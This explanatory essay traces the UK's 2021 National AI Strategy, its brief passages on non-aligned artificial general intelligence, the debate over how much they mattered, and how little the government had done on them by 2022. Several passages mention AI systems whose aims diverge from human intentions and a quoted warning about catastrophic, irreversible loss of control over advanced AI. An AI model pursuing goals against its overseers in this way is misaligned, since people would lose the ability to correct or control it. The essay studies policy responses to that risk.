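# The UK's 2021 National AI Strategy and the long-term risk of artificial general intelligence

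## What the 2021 strategy planned and what it said about artificial general intelligence

The National AI Strategy is a ten-year plan for artificial intelligence (AI) that the UK government published on 22 September 2021. Ministers wanted to make Britain "a global AI superpower", and most of the plan's sixty-odd pages deal with research, skills, business and regulation. Two short passages deal with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. Nobody had built AGI in 2021, but the government wrote that it took the long-term risk of AGI seriously and promised some work on it.

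In November 2023 the UK hosted an international AI Safety Summit and set up a state institute to test advanced AI. In hindsight, the 2021 strategy's wording on artificial general intelligence can look like an early sign of both. How strongly it supports that reading depends on what the government committed itself to.

### Who wrote it and what came before

The Office for AI, a joint unit of the digital and business departments, wrote the strategy and was responsible for delivering it. Nadine Dorries, Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, and Kwasi Kwarteng, the Business Secretary, signed its opening pages. Dorries's department (DCMS) formally presented it to Parliament as Command Paper 525. Chris Philp, a junior DCMS minister, spoke for it at the launch.

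A University of Birmingham commentary called the new strategy "reassuringly familiar" and traced it to a 2017 report on growing the UK's AI industry by the computer scientist Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti. Ministers responded to that report in April 2018 with the AI Sector Deal, an agreement with industry and universities worth nearly £1 billion. The deal led to the Office for AI and the AI Council, an independent group of experts from business, universities and the public sector that began advising the government in 2019. Parliament also pressed the government. *National AI Strategy*, a note by the law firm CMS, began its account of the events leading to the strategy with a House of Lords committee report from late 2020 subtitled "No Room for Complacency".

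The UK AI Council's *AI Roadmap* of January 2021 directly prompted the strategy. It made 16 recommendations and called above all for a national strategy that would set priorities and a timetable. The Council urged the government to "double down" on its recent investments and to plan for the next 10 to 50 years. The strategy's mention of AGI did not come from the text of the Roadmap, which does not mention AGI despite this long horizon and a list of outside contributors that includes Demis Hassabis, head of the London AI company DeepMind, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist well known for his warnings about advanced AI.

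The government had already outlined the plan publicly in March 2021, when Oliver Dowden, who then held Dorries's post, accepted the Council's main recommendation. The UK Government's *New strategy to unleash the transformational power of Artificial Intelligence* announced that decision and gave the coming plan three themes: economic growth, "ethical, safe and trustworthy" AI, and resilience through skills and research.

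### Assumptions, pillars and a definition

The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) starts from three assumptions about the coming decade. The first is that progress in AI depends on access to people, data, finance and "compute" (computing power), and that countries compete for all four. The second is that AI will become mainstream in much of the economy, so the government must act if every sector and region is to gain. The third is that regulation will have to keep up. None of them concerns how capable AI systems might be by 2031, which would seem a natural starting point for a ten-year plan. The closest the strategy comes to a forecast is in the chapter on research, where the government expected the next decade's breakthroughs to be as transformative as those of the last, which included deep learning, the method behind most modern AI.

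Each assumption has a matching "pillar", or group of policies.

Pillar 1 covers investment. Its main action was a new National AI Research and Innovation Programme under UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the state body that funds research. The Office for AI and UKRI would also review how much computing power the country needed. One aim of the programme was to lead the world in "the development of frontier AI". The strategy used "frontier AI" to describe something Britain hoped to build, before the government adopted the term in 2023 for the most capable general-purpose models and the dangers they might pose.

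Pillar 2 is about getting organisations to use AI. Research for DCMS had found that 27% of UK organisations had put AI into their business processes, while 33% had not and had no plans to. The government promised a programme for sectors that used little AI but might gain from it, such as energy and farming, and a separate strategy for AI in health and social care.

The main promise of Pillar 3, on governance, was a White Paper (a document that sets out proposed policy, often before legislation) on regulating AI, due in early 2022. Since 2018 the government had left AI to existing regulators, each in its own field. It now planned to compare that approach with cutting rules that held back innovation and with adding AI-specific principles that would apply across all fields. It also planned to pilot an AI Standards Hub to coordinate British work on international technical standards.

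The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) defines AI loosely as "Machines that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence", especially machines that learn from data how to do so. The first web version has "performed by" in place of "requiring". The law firm Clifford Chance quoted the earlier wording in *UK aims to become a global AI superpower* (2021) and judged the strategy's definitions imprecise. The government conceded that no single definition would suit every purpose, and it had written a separate legal one for the National Security and Investment Act, which lets ministers screen investments that may threaten national security. The general definition has no scale of capability, so it doesn't help a reader distinguish AGI from other AI. An email spam filter meets it, and so would a machine that could do any job a person can.

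### "The longer term"

The first AGI passage comes early, on page 17, between a discussion of diversity in the AI workforce and an account of past investment. It opens with a caution about prediction. The government wrote that waves of hype since the 1950s had been followed by "AI winters", when disappointed backers lost interest and funding fell, and that the promised machines had always stayed "about 20 years away". The AI Council had described the same history in its Roadmap but concluded, more optimistically, that this time was different.

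The National AI Strategy said that concern about AI safety and "non-human-aligned systems", whose aims or behaviour do not match what people intend, was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field", even though AGI might seem like science fiction. The government's "first focus" would be the economic and social effects of systems that already existed. But it also took "the firm stance" that it was critical to watch how the technology developed, to take seriously the possibility of AGI and "more general AI", and to steer the technology in a peaceful direction that fitted human aims.

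This sounds firmer than it is. The government accepted that AGI was possible and that the possibility deserved attention, but it gave no probability or date. It would have struggled to justify a date after mocking seventy years of failed predictions.

Three footnotes support the passage. The first cites *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016), an article in *MIT Technology Review* which argued that many prominent experts saw AI as a possible threat to human existence. Allan Dafoe was then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell also contributed to the Roadmap. They argued that a machine could be dangerous without being conscious or malevolent, because a process that pursues a goal more intelligently than the people who specified the goal may have unpredictable and irreversible results. The second footnote cites Russell's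 book *Human Compatible* (2019), which develops that argument and proposes building machines that remain uncertain about what people want. Two of the three references are therefore to Russell's work. He is an eminent researcher and a co-author of the standard textbook on AI, but a reader who wanted evidence that the worry was widespread would have needed references to work by more researchers.

The third footnote, attached to the "firm stance" sentence, cites *Pioneering a New National Security*, a 2021 paper on the ethics of AI from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The paper is a weak source for the sentence as a whole, because it doesn't support taking AGI seriously. On page 11 GCHQ rules out, for the foreseeable future, any computer that could truly replace a human being, and says that machines with "general intelligence", such as HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, remain "firmly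 the stuff of science fiction". But the Office for AI may have meant the footnote to cover only the words about a human-aligned direction, which come just before the mark at the end of the sentence. The paper would fit that purpose, since it is largely about keeping AI in line with human values.

After the "firm stance", the government wrote that full AGI would transform almost every part of life, but that other challenges could arrive much sooner. AI could change the world as much as the car or the internet had, "long before any system 'wakes up'". That phrase fits badly with the first footnote, since Dafoe and Russell had expressly denied that the danger depends on a machine waking up. At the end of the passage, the government accepted a responsibility to look at both the "extreme risks" of AGI and the "dual-use threats" of existing technology, meaning threats from technology that has both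 peaceful and hostile uses.

### The best-known sentence and the promises after it

The second passage is the last part of Pillar 3, under the heading "AI risk, safety, and long-term development". In its first sentence, which is the one people quote, the government says it takes seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", which could change Britain and the rest of the world in ways nobody can predict. Campaigners had pressed for wording of this kind. It goes further than page 17, where the government had taken a possibility seriously, because it names a risk and, with the word "non-aligned", the source of that risk.

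The next sentence moves on to deepfakes (convincing fake video or audio generated by AI), misinformation from authoritarian regimes, and attacks on consumers or critical infrastructure. AGI does not come up by name again. The government did say it wanted to protect the country from "unsafe future versions of the technology itself" as well as from people who misuse AI.

The strategy makes five commitments that bear on long-term risk, spread across the summary table of key actions near the front, the prose of the passage, and the numbered list of ten actions that closes Pillar 3.

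| Commitment | Summary table | Prose of the passage | Ten Pillar 3 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up medium- and long-term horizon scanning, to make government more aware of AI safety | Yes, within 6 months | No | No |
| Coordinate a cross-government process to assess long-term AI safety and risks | No | Yes | Yes, action 9 |
| Monitor progress in AI in a "more precise and timely" way | No | Yes | No |
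| Consider "narrow and more general AI" as a top-level security issue | No | Yes | No |
| Work with national security bodies, defence and leading researchers on catastrophic risks | Yes, within "12 months and beyond" | No | Yes, action 10 |

Horizon scanning is the regular search for early signs of developments that may matter to policy later. "Narrow" AI does one kind of task, such as recognising faces. The cross-government process was the most detailed of the five. The Office for AI would run it, and it would include assessing how much technical expertise the government had and whether research infrastructure would be worth paying for.

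No commitment appears in all three places, and two of the mismatches affect what the government could later be held to. Horizon scanning, the only item with a near deadline, is in the summary table but not among the ten actions. The cross-government process is action 9 but is not in the table. The two lines may describe the same work under different names. If they do not, the ten actions omit the government's most urgent promise on AI safety, and the table omits its most specific one. The deadline for horizon scanning is also uncertain. The PDF gives six months, which would mean March 2022, but the first web version lists the item under "next 6-12 months", which extends the deadline to September. The PDF is labelled "Version 1.2" and is probably the later text, but the publication page for the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) lists no correction, only a December 2022 update that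 added an infographic.

The wording on catastrophic risk also differs between the summary table and action 10. According to the table, officials and researchers would work out "what public sector actions can safely advance AI and mitigate catastrophic risks". In action 10 they would work out "how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". The table combines advancing AI with reducing risk, and covers only public sector actions. Action 10 drops the first aim and goes further on the second, from reducing the risks to preventing them. Both versions promise only to improve understanding, and neither mentions AGI or explains which risks count as catastrophic.

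The five actions commit the government to assess, monitor, consider and understand. None would have required a company to test a model, disclose a risk or delay a release. The only enforceable power in the passage is the National Security and Investment Act, which the government meant to use against "a small number of potentially concerning actors". The Act deals with hostile investors and does not address an unsafe system built by a friendly company. The passage also points to work under way elsewhere, including a coming National Resilience Strategy and the new research programme, whose emphasis on AI theory the government said would "support safety".

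### What the wording left out

The government never defined AGI. It used "AGI", "full AGI" and "more general AI" without explaining how they differ, so its officials had no test for whether the AI they were meant to watch for was getting closer. "More general AI" may have been the most useful of these terms, since it can cover systems that fall well short of human range, but it sets no minimum level of generality, which makes it hard to monitor.

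The strategy did not name a responsible official either. The Office for AI would coordinate the cross-government process, but the strategy assigned horizon scanning, closer monitoring and the work on catastrophic risk only to "the government" or to nobody.

Ministers did not publicise the AGI passages. The launch press release, the UK Government's *New ten-year plan to make the UK a global AI superpower*, covers the research programme, the computing review, copyright and the standards hub, with endorsements from more than a dozen executives and scientists, including Hassabis. It does not mention AGI or long-term risk. The written statement that ministers made to Parliament the same day, DCMS's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2021), does not mention them either.

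That statement did promise a plan for carrying out the strategy and monitoring its success, and the strategy itself said the government would publish a set of numerical indicators separately. In September 2021, none of the five commitments had a measure of success, though one might have followed. The strategy puts government investment in AI since 2014 at more than £2.3 billion, but it attaches no sum to the work on long-term risk. In slides presenting the strategy, Tom Rodden said the level of investment would come in an action plan after the Spending Review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets. Until then, nobody outside government could tell whether it meant to spend anything on that work.

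## Three readings of the passage on artificial general intelligence

Readers disagree about how much the strategy's wording on AGI mattered. Researchers who study catastrophic risk welcomed it as a real commitment. Others see the strategy as a plan for economic growth in which two short passages on AGI had little importance. Some critics of AI policy think governments should give AGI less attention because they neglect the harm AI already does.

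### A real commitment

The warmest response came from two researchers who work on threats to humanity's survival: Toby Ord, a senior research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). In a joint statement, they wrote that the government was "taking a leadership position" by accepting a responsibility to anticipate and manage the risks of AI. They picked out its commitments on horizon scanning, progress monitoring, AI safety research and computing power for academics, and said ministers now had to fund these in the coming Spending Review.

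Their list was generous to the government, which had promised only to review the country's computing needs, not to meet them, and had said of safety research only that work on AI theory would help. The two men also had an interest in the matter, since they offered their institutes' help and were obvious candidates for the "leading researchers" whom officials had promised to consult. Still, they asked for money as well, so they evidently did not think the government's statements were enough.

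The best argument for their view is that the wording was new. They later wrote a CSER paper, *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, with Angus Mercer, who ran the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank. The paper counted the AGI sentence among the past year's progress and said the government had affirmed the risk "for the first time". It also helps to explain why a separate process for long-term AI risk might have mattered. A parliamentary committee had found that the government's main assessment of national risks neglected dangers unlikely to arise within two years, and in 2021 almost everyone would have said AGI was much further away than that.

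Once the sentence was published, campaigners could also quote it back to ministers, as this paper does. It asks the government to "build on the commitments" by tracking AI progress better and bringing in more technical experts, which suggests the three men thought the government was not yet doing enough of either.

### *Future Proof* and the claim of influence

Both requests go back to *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), a report that Mercer's think tank published in June 2021, three months before the strategy. *Future Proof* called for the government to build "extreme risks" into its planning, including the AI strategy it was then writing. The term covered threats with a global reach, up to and including human extinction. Ord had put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six.

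Their chapter on AI begins with existing technology, covering misuse, accidents, and slower "structural" changes such as mass unemployment or the concentration of power in a few companies and states. It then turns to human-level AI, citing a survey of hundreds of scientists whose median forecast for it was 2040. They wrote that such a system would be an extreme risk if it were "not aligned with human objectives and values". They rated the government's attention to AI as amber, meaning it had some policy on these risks but not much.

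The table sets their five recommendations on AI, and two on research that bear on it, against the nearest promise in the strategy.

| What Ord and colleagues recommended | Yearly cost | Nearest promise in the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Better foresight and tracking of progress in AI research | £600,000 | Horizon scanning, and "more precise and timely" monitoring of progress |
| More technical AI experts in government, partly through a fellowship scheme | £1.5 million | Evaluate the technical expertise that government has |
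| Keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications | Not given | None |
| Stress-test computer and AI systems throughout their lifetimes | £200,000 | None, though a roadmap for "AI assurance" (outside checks on AI systems) comes nearest |
| Change the Ministry of Defence's definition of lethal autonomous weapons | Not given | None, though the ministry would publish its approach to using AI |
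| A free pool of computing power for socially useful work and AI safety research | £35 million | Evaluate the worth of research infrastructure, and review national computing needs |
| More spending on AI safety research | Not given | A research programme whose emphasis on AI theory would "support safety" |

The strategy closely matches the report on foresight and tracking. On experts and computing, the government promised to assess things that the report wanted it to pay for. The report's costed items come to £37.3 million a year, nearly all of it for computing, while the strategy gave no figure for any of its work on long-term risk. Two of the recommendations with no real counterpart in the strategy concern defence, which the Office for AI could not have settled from within the digital and business departments, so their absence is little evidence of whether its officials had read the report.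 The wording is also similar, with the government writing of "non-aligned" AGI where the report had warned of human-level AI that was "not aligned" with human values.

Some supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes AI risk very seriously, have gone further and claimed online that the report influenced British policy at the highest levels. They cite the strategy's section on AGI as an example. This is a weak argument, because they are using the passage as evidence of its own origin.

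The similarities between *Future Proof* and the strategy show that their authors wanted similar things, but not that one group copied the other, because both may have drawn on the same sources. The government's Integrated Review of security and defence, published in March 2021, had already called for attention to "low-probability, catastrophic-impact threats", and Ord and colleagues quoted it with approval. The campaigners' language on catastrophic risk was therefore partly the government's own. The Office for AI cited Stuart Russell, Allan Dafoe and GCHQ in its footnotes to the AGI passages, but not *Future Proof*.

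The report could certainly have reached the right people. Ord had advised the Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office, and Sophie Dannreuther, the third lead author, had worked in the Cabinet Office as a strategy consultant. CSER quotes Penny Mordaunt, then Paymaster General, as saying in July 2021 that the government needed to "follow and understand" the work of organisations like FHI on questions including "the prospects of humanity against AI". This is good evidence that a minister was paying attention to Ord's institute, but she was talking about national resilience and did not say who had influenced the AI strategy.

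No official appears to have confirmed publicly that *Future Proof* shaped the passage. Markus Anderljung, who helped with the report's AI chapter, later co-wrote a history of British AI regulation, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). *From Turing to Tomorrow* notes that a section at the end of the strategy proposed future work on catastrophic dangers, but does not trace that section to *Future Proof*. The timing and the contacts make some influence seem likely, but its extent is unknown.

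### A signal inside a growth plan

The same history is the best evidence for a more modest reading. Ritchie and colleagues wrote it at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that works on the risks of advanced AI, so they had good reason to emphasise the AGI passage, but they gave it only one sentence. In their account, the government's regulatory focus in 2021 stayed on bias, lack of transparency and disruption to jobs. They trace this division of attention back to the 2010s, when safety researchers worried about future systems and legislators about those already in use.

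The layout of Pillar 3, the strategy's chapter on governance, supports them. The UK Government wanted "the most trusted and pro-innovation system for AI governance in the world" and listed six ways to achieve it, including technical standards, better-equipped regulators and international agreements. Long-term safety is not on that list, but it appears in the last two of the chapter's ten actions.

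A more serious difficulty is that the regulatory plan had no place for AGI. The government argued that AI should be left to existing regulators because harm arises in particular uses, and any set of rules would have to deal with the detail "at the level of individual harms and use cases". This makes sense for a tool that reads X-rays or a program that approves loans, because a medical or financial regulator already understands the setting. But a non-aligned AGI would be dangerous because of its own behaviour, whatever sector it was used in, and no regulator would clearly be responsible for it. The government admitted that issues might "fall between the gaps", but it was thinking of regulators with overlapping duties. A few pages later it said it took the risk of non-aligned AGI seriously, but none of the options it was considering for the White Paper was an obvious answer to that risk.

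Academics commenting soon after publication took a similar view of the whole document. They saw the strategy mainly as a signal of Britain's economic and geopolitical intentions, with innovation ahead of everything else, and as a starting point for governing AI more than a roadmap. The AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the technology industry, has since complained that a wish to outperform other countries dominates Britain's industrial approach to AI. Even the objections in launch week were about growth, with Tech Monitor reporting critics' worry that the benefits of public investment would go to the tech giants.

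The AGI passage can still have substance even if the strategy was a signal. The commentators applied that word to the entire plan, including promises to business that the government plainly meant to keep. A signal can also have effects inside government. In 2020, a civil servant who wanted to spend time on AI risk would have struggled to cite a policy that justified it. After September 2021, they could cite the strategy, which was published as a Command Paper.

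### Attention in the wrong place

The third view predates the strategy and appears in the House of Lords report *AI in the UK* (2018). A select committee chaired by Lord Clement-Jones spent about nine months studying the economic, ethical and social effects of AI. The committee wrote that it had discussed superintelligent machines but believed the real opportunities and risks to be "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". It said there had been "little to no progress" towards AGI and kept its inquiry almost entirely to narrow AI. It was worried about prejudice built into automated decisions, systems that nobody could explain, large companies' control over data, and the effect on jobs.

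The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018), published by the British think tank within days of the Lords committee's report, raised concerns about what the committee had left out and asked sarcastically what sort of fantasist would fear superintelligent machines. The Lords have since come to take the risk much more seriously. In a January 2026 Lords debate on superintelligent AI, republished on the website Parallel Parliament (2026), one speaker quoted a warning from the government's own AI Security Institute about a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems".

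The committee's technical judgement looks weaker now than when it was made, but its point about priorities does not depend on AGI being far away. A government has a limited number of officials who understand AI, and any time they spend on future systems leaves less for biased systems already in use. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) makes the same argument. The organisation, which campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects that AGI gets "outsized attention" when highly capable models already need urgent governance.

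Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) was ruder, claiming that "weirdos" with fringe beliefs about the future had captured Westminster. Another complaint is that fear of distant risks costs the country money. According to LBC's *UK should be more positive about AI*, Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, warned against missing opportunities "out of caution for far-off and improbable risks". A minister could not satisfy both Stowell and AlgorithmWatch simply by dropping AGI, because Stowell wanted attention to go to growth, while AlgorithmWatch wants it to go to people AI is already harming.

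These critics were writing about AI policy in general, before the strategy or well after it, and the AGI passage itself seems to have provoked little protest in 2021. That is understandable, because the government had put existing systems first and said that other risks needed attention "here and now". It was claiming, in effect, to look at both present and long-term risks. That claim doesn't settle how a small unit like the Office for AI should divide its time. But the passage could have been a harmful distraction only if somebody spent a fair amount of time or money on it, so if it was only a signal, it can't have distracted anyone very much.

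The campaigners were also concerned with AI systems that already existed in 2021, as well as those of the far future. Ord and colleagues wanted AI kept away from nuclear weapons and tested for flaws before accidents happened.

### Boris Johnson at the United Nations

Boris Johnson, who was Prime Minister when the strategy came out, had raised the subject two years earlier. In *PM speech to the UN General Assembly* (Johnson, 2019), he asked whether AI would bring robots that look after the elderly or "pink eyed terminators" that travel back in time to wipe out humanity. Ritchie and colleagues treat the speech as bringing attention back to the most extreme risks, but add that it did not immediately lead to policy.

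That reads rather a lot into one joke. Johnson mentions the terminators in a series of paired hopes and fears about new technology, shortly before "terrifying limbless chickens". Most of the speech is about surveillance, the ownership of data, and algorithms that decide who gets a mortgage or an operation, so his concerns are closer to the Lords committee's than to Ord's. He also said he "totally" rejected "anti-scientific pessimism". Arab News' *Limbless chickens, killer robots* (2019) described a light tone that drew laughs and baffled looks from delegates.

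Johnson's more serious proposal was for common global principles on emerging technology, and he invited the delegates to a summit in London the following year to work on them. In 2018, the Lords committee had asked for a global summit on AI. Both are evidence that British politicians already wanted to host global talks on technology when no one in government had yet written about non-aligned AGI.

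### The facts that would decide between them

The strategy's wording is compatible with all three views. Choosing between them requires knowing whether officials did the horizon scanning and set up the cross-government process, and whether the Spending Review funded any of this work. If officials did very little, Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh's praise was premature, and the critics of AGI talk had little to complain about in 2021.

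The other question is whether the passage influenced what ministers did about advanced AI in 2023. Even if the government kept the promise in the passage, that would not prove influence, because Ritchie and colleagues offer a rival explanation, that the arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022 spurred concern. The passage could also have had influence if the government neglected the promise, since an official who needed a precedent quickly could still have used it.

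## What the government did about its long-term risk commitments by the end of 2022

By the end of 2022, the government had taken little visible action on its five commitments on long-term risk. The clearest progress was in defence. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) undertook to consider "extreme and even existential risks" from AI, after outside researchers who study such risks had commented on drafts. There was much less public evidence of action by the Office for AI, which was supposed to coordinate the work. On 18 July 2022, ministers published the UK Government's AI Action Plan, the official progress report on the National AI Strategy, alongside a paper on regulation, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022). Neither reported that anyone had started the horizon scanning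 or the cross-government process.

| Commitment in the strategy | Deadline | What the government's 2022 documents show |
|---|---|---|
| Set up horizon scanning to make government more aware of AI safety | March 2022 (September 2022 in the first web version) | In July 2022 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport was still considering how to provide horizon scanning for its regulatory plans |
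| Coordinate a cross-government process to assess long-term AI safety and risks | None | No mention in the Action Plan or the regulation paper |
| Monitor progress in AI more precisely and quickly | None | Officials were gathering data on the size of the AI industry, with no mention of what AI systems could do |
| Consider "narrow and more general AI" as a top-level security issue | None | The Ministry of Defence undertook to consider existential risks |
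| Work with national security bodies, defence and leading researchers on catastrophic risks | "12 months and beyond" | Researchers advised the ministry on risks from military AI |

### The AI Action Plan

Dorries and Kwarteng, who had signed the strategy, also signed the foreword to the Action Plan. The Action Plan lists what departments had done under each of the three pillars. Under Pillar 1, the Treasury had announced £117 million for centres that train doctoral students in AI, and the Office for AI had announced funding for up to 2,000 scholarships on master's conversion courses. Under Pillar 2, the Home Office had committed more than £7 million to a database of child abuse images that makes some use of AI, and the Rural Payments Agency was updating a map that uses AI and satellite data to work out what farmers are growing. The entries under Pillar 3 include the pilot of the AI Standards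 Hub and an £8.5 million research programme on AI ethics and regulation.

The departments went into detail but did not mention AGI, catastrophic risk, long-term AI safety or horizon scanning. They also did not name the National AI Research and Innovation Programme, which was supposed to support safety. When they discussed safety, it was in areas like medical AI and self-driving vehicles. Each pillar also has a short passage on future work. For Pillar 3, the UK Government planned to spend the next year on the White Paper, technical standards and international influence, so there was no sign that work on long-term risk was about to begin.

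The government also fell behind on commitments unrelated to AGI. It had promised to publish a review of national computing needs within six months, but ten months later DCMS reported as progress that it had launched one.

The most likely reason the Action Plan doesn't mention work on long-term AI risk is that there was little to report by July 2022, but the omission doesn't prove that nothing happened. Ministers described the plan as a showcase, so it may have left out minor work such as a few meetings between officials. Some of the work may also have been secret. But secrecy is a poor explanation for the missing horizon scanning, because the government had announced it publicly and could have confirmed that it existed without revealing what it found. Even GCHQ contributed an entry, on its internal rules for the ethical use of AI. A minister's answer in Parliament, an Office for AI job advert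 or an official's evidence to a select committee could still show that more was done.

### "Hypothetical or low risks"

In its regulation paper, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport proposed six principles for AI, covering safety, security, transparency, fairness, legal responsibility and people's ability to challenge decisions. Existing regulators would apply them in their own fields, at first without any new law. The department would ask them to focus on "high risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks".

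That phrase treats hypothetical risks and low risks as the same. A low risk is unlikely to happen or would do little damage, but a hypothetical risk is one where the harm has not happened yet, and it may be both likely and serious. Non-aligned AGI was a hypothetical risk in 2022 because nobody had built AGI. A regulator who followed the instruction literally would have ignored a risk that the government had said, ten months earlier, it took seriously.

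The two positions could be reconciled if central government was preparing for AGI itself. The department was addressing sector regulators, and nobody would expect the medicines regulator, for example, to do that job. Central government could have done it without adding to start-ups' paperwork, but the department did not say who in central government was responsible. Near the end of the paper, it listed a "holistic horizon scanning function" for "immediate and long-term risks" among the matters it would consider before the White Paper. The tighter deadline for horizon scanning on AI safety had passed four months earlier. The two functions may have been different, with one meant to keep regulation up to date and the other to inform the whole of government. But if officials had already set up the second, this paper was the obvious place to mention it.

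The department did consider the most advanced AI of the day. One of its examples is a start-up that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, to sell legal and financial advice. A footnote names OpenAI's GPT-3, DeepMind's Chinchilla and Google's LaMDA. The department listed breaches of privacy, harmful language and bias as the dangers of such models, and it set out to resolve the start-up's uncertainty about the cost of complying with regulation.

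"Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI" came closest to the worry about non-aligned systems when it explained why AI needs special treatment. It described AI systems as autonomous, because they can make decisions that nobody specifically intended and that no person is supervising at the time. Its remedy was to make sure that an identifiable person or company is always legally liable. Liability can provide compensation after a car crash or a bad loan decision, but it would be little help after a catastrophe on the scale that Ord and his colleagues had in mind.

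### The Defence AI Strategy

Most of the defence strategy, published on 15 June 2022, is about getting the armed forces to use AI quickly. The passage on existential risks is in a chapter on global security, where the Ministry of Defence also said that its risk management must be "suitably adapted to the uncertainty". The Office for AI had not used a word as strong as "existential" in its own passages on AGI. The ministry named Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience as sources of expertise on AI ethics and safety.

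The ministry did not explain which existential risks it meant. The surrounding pages discuss disinformation, shortages of computer chips, and the danger that machines reacting to each other at great speed could escalate a conflict, perhaps a nuclear one. Some of these dangers could arise by accident as well as through an enemy's malice. But the ministry also wrote that "as an enabling technology, AI is not itself a threat", which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a non-aligned AGI, because such a system would itself be the threat, whoever owned it.

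The best evidence that the government kept its promise to work with "leading researchers" comes from the researchers themselves. Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues wrote in *The UK Defence AI Strategy* that they had commented on parts of earlier drafts of the ministry's strategy and had been working with the ministry on ways to reduce the risks of military AI. Their group included Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had praised the national strategy the year before, and Anderljung, who had helped with *Future Proof*. They listed the sentence on existential risks among the commitments that reflected their recommendations. This is their own account, and they had reason to describe their role favourably. Still, it is better evidence of influence than any produced for the AGI passage of 2021, because they describe contact with the officials writing the document.

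The cooperation Whittlestone and colleagues describe was narrower than the government's promise, which had covered catastrophic risks in general. The ministry had agreed to consider existential risk but had not settled who would do this work. Whittlestone and colleagues said it was "not clear" how the ministry would recognise extreme risks in practice, and pointed out that this takes different expertise from spotting more immediate ones. They suggested a panel of advisers on extreme risks and offered to support it.

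The Ministry of Defence also partly met the request in *Future Proof* to keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications. It promised that "human political control" of Britain's nuclear weapons would continue "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". This rules out AI deciding to launch the weapons, but allows it in the systems that warn and advise the people who decide.

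The government also did roughly what it had said it would do with the National Security and Investment Act. The ministry listed the Act's powers among its tools for protecting British technology, in a passage about Russia, Iran and China. The Action Plan reported the Act's launch among the government's measures on skills and investment, as a way to intervene in attempts to buy British AI companies.

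### The Resilience Framework

The 2021 strategy had left part of the problem to a National Resilience Strategy, which would review the government's approach to emerging technologies. On 19 December 2022, the government eventually published a Resilience Framework instead. The framework promised that by 2030 every national risk, including "complex and catastrophic risks", would have a clear owner within government (UK Government, 2022). It drew on a lesson from COVID-19, before which officials had understood the danger of pandemic flu but had treated it as a health emergency, and so had done little planning outside the health sector. The government now thought it might need to change which departments were responsible for a small number of catastrophic risks.

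AGI would seem well suited to this treatment, since it would affect every department and none was responsible for it. But the foreword, summary and risk chapter do not name any risk from AI, and refer instead to "rapid technological change". The promised clarification of roles applied to risks in the National Security Risk Assessment, the government's main list of national risks, much of which is confidential. If AGI was not on that list, it would not get an owner under the new system.

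The assessment's timescale made it unlikely to cover AGI. The UK Government planned to look five years ahead for some risks, having previously looked two years ahead for most. This answered part of Parliament's criticism, but the survey of scientists in *Future Proof* had put human-level AI at around 2040, eighteen years away. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Response to the UK Government’s National Resilience Framework* proposed looking 15 to 25 years ahead for long-running catastrophic and existential risks, and possibly keeping a separate register for them. It welcomed the promise of clear ownership but called for extreme risks from AI, climate and biosecurity to "feature more prominently", as the Cabinet Office had wanted when the work began.

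The government had some long-range horizon scanning. The Framework describes a foresight project at the Government Office for Science that follows long-term trends in technology, the economy and the environment, and ministers said they would make more use of such tools. This project is the closest the Framework comes to the function promised in 2021, but its description covers broad trends and includes nothing specific to AI safety. A year later, in the foreword to a progress update on the Framework, the UK Government (2023) named the misuse of AI among the country's risks.

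### Missed deadlines and three prime ministers

The government had also made promises about process that would have let outsiders check on its other promises, but it kept few of them on time. The strategy had said that "detailed and measurable plans" for its first stage would follow before the end of 2021. Those plans became the Action Plan of July 2022, which mostly recorded past activity. The White Paper on regulation was due in early 2022. By July the government had postponed it to the end of the year, and it came out in March 2023.

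The UK Government made less progress on the numerical indicators, which it had promised in 2021 to publish at regular intervals "to hold ourselves to account". In July 2022 it was still "committed to developing appropriate metrics". According to Rodden's slides, the Action Plan would give the level of investment in AI, but ministers listed sums only for individual projects, none of them for long-term risk, and gave no budget for the strategy as a whole. They also promised to update the Action Plan every year. The first update was not due until July 2023, so they had not broken that promise by the end of 2022, but the UK Government's page for the plan still lists only the original version.

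Political turnover is a reasonable excuse for the White Paper's second delay, from late 2022 to March 2023, and may also have held up the Resilience Framework. Boris Johnson announced his resignation on 7 July 2022, Liz Truss replaced him on 6 September, and Rishi Sunak replaced her on 25 October. Each change brought new ministers, who needed time to learn their subjects and might have had different priorities. Work that requires several departments to cooperate is especially likely to stall when it is unclear who will soon be in charge.

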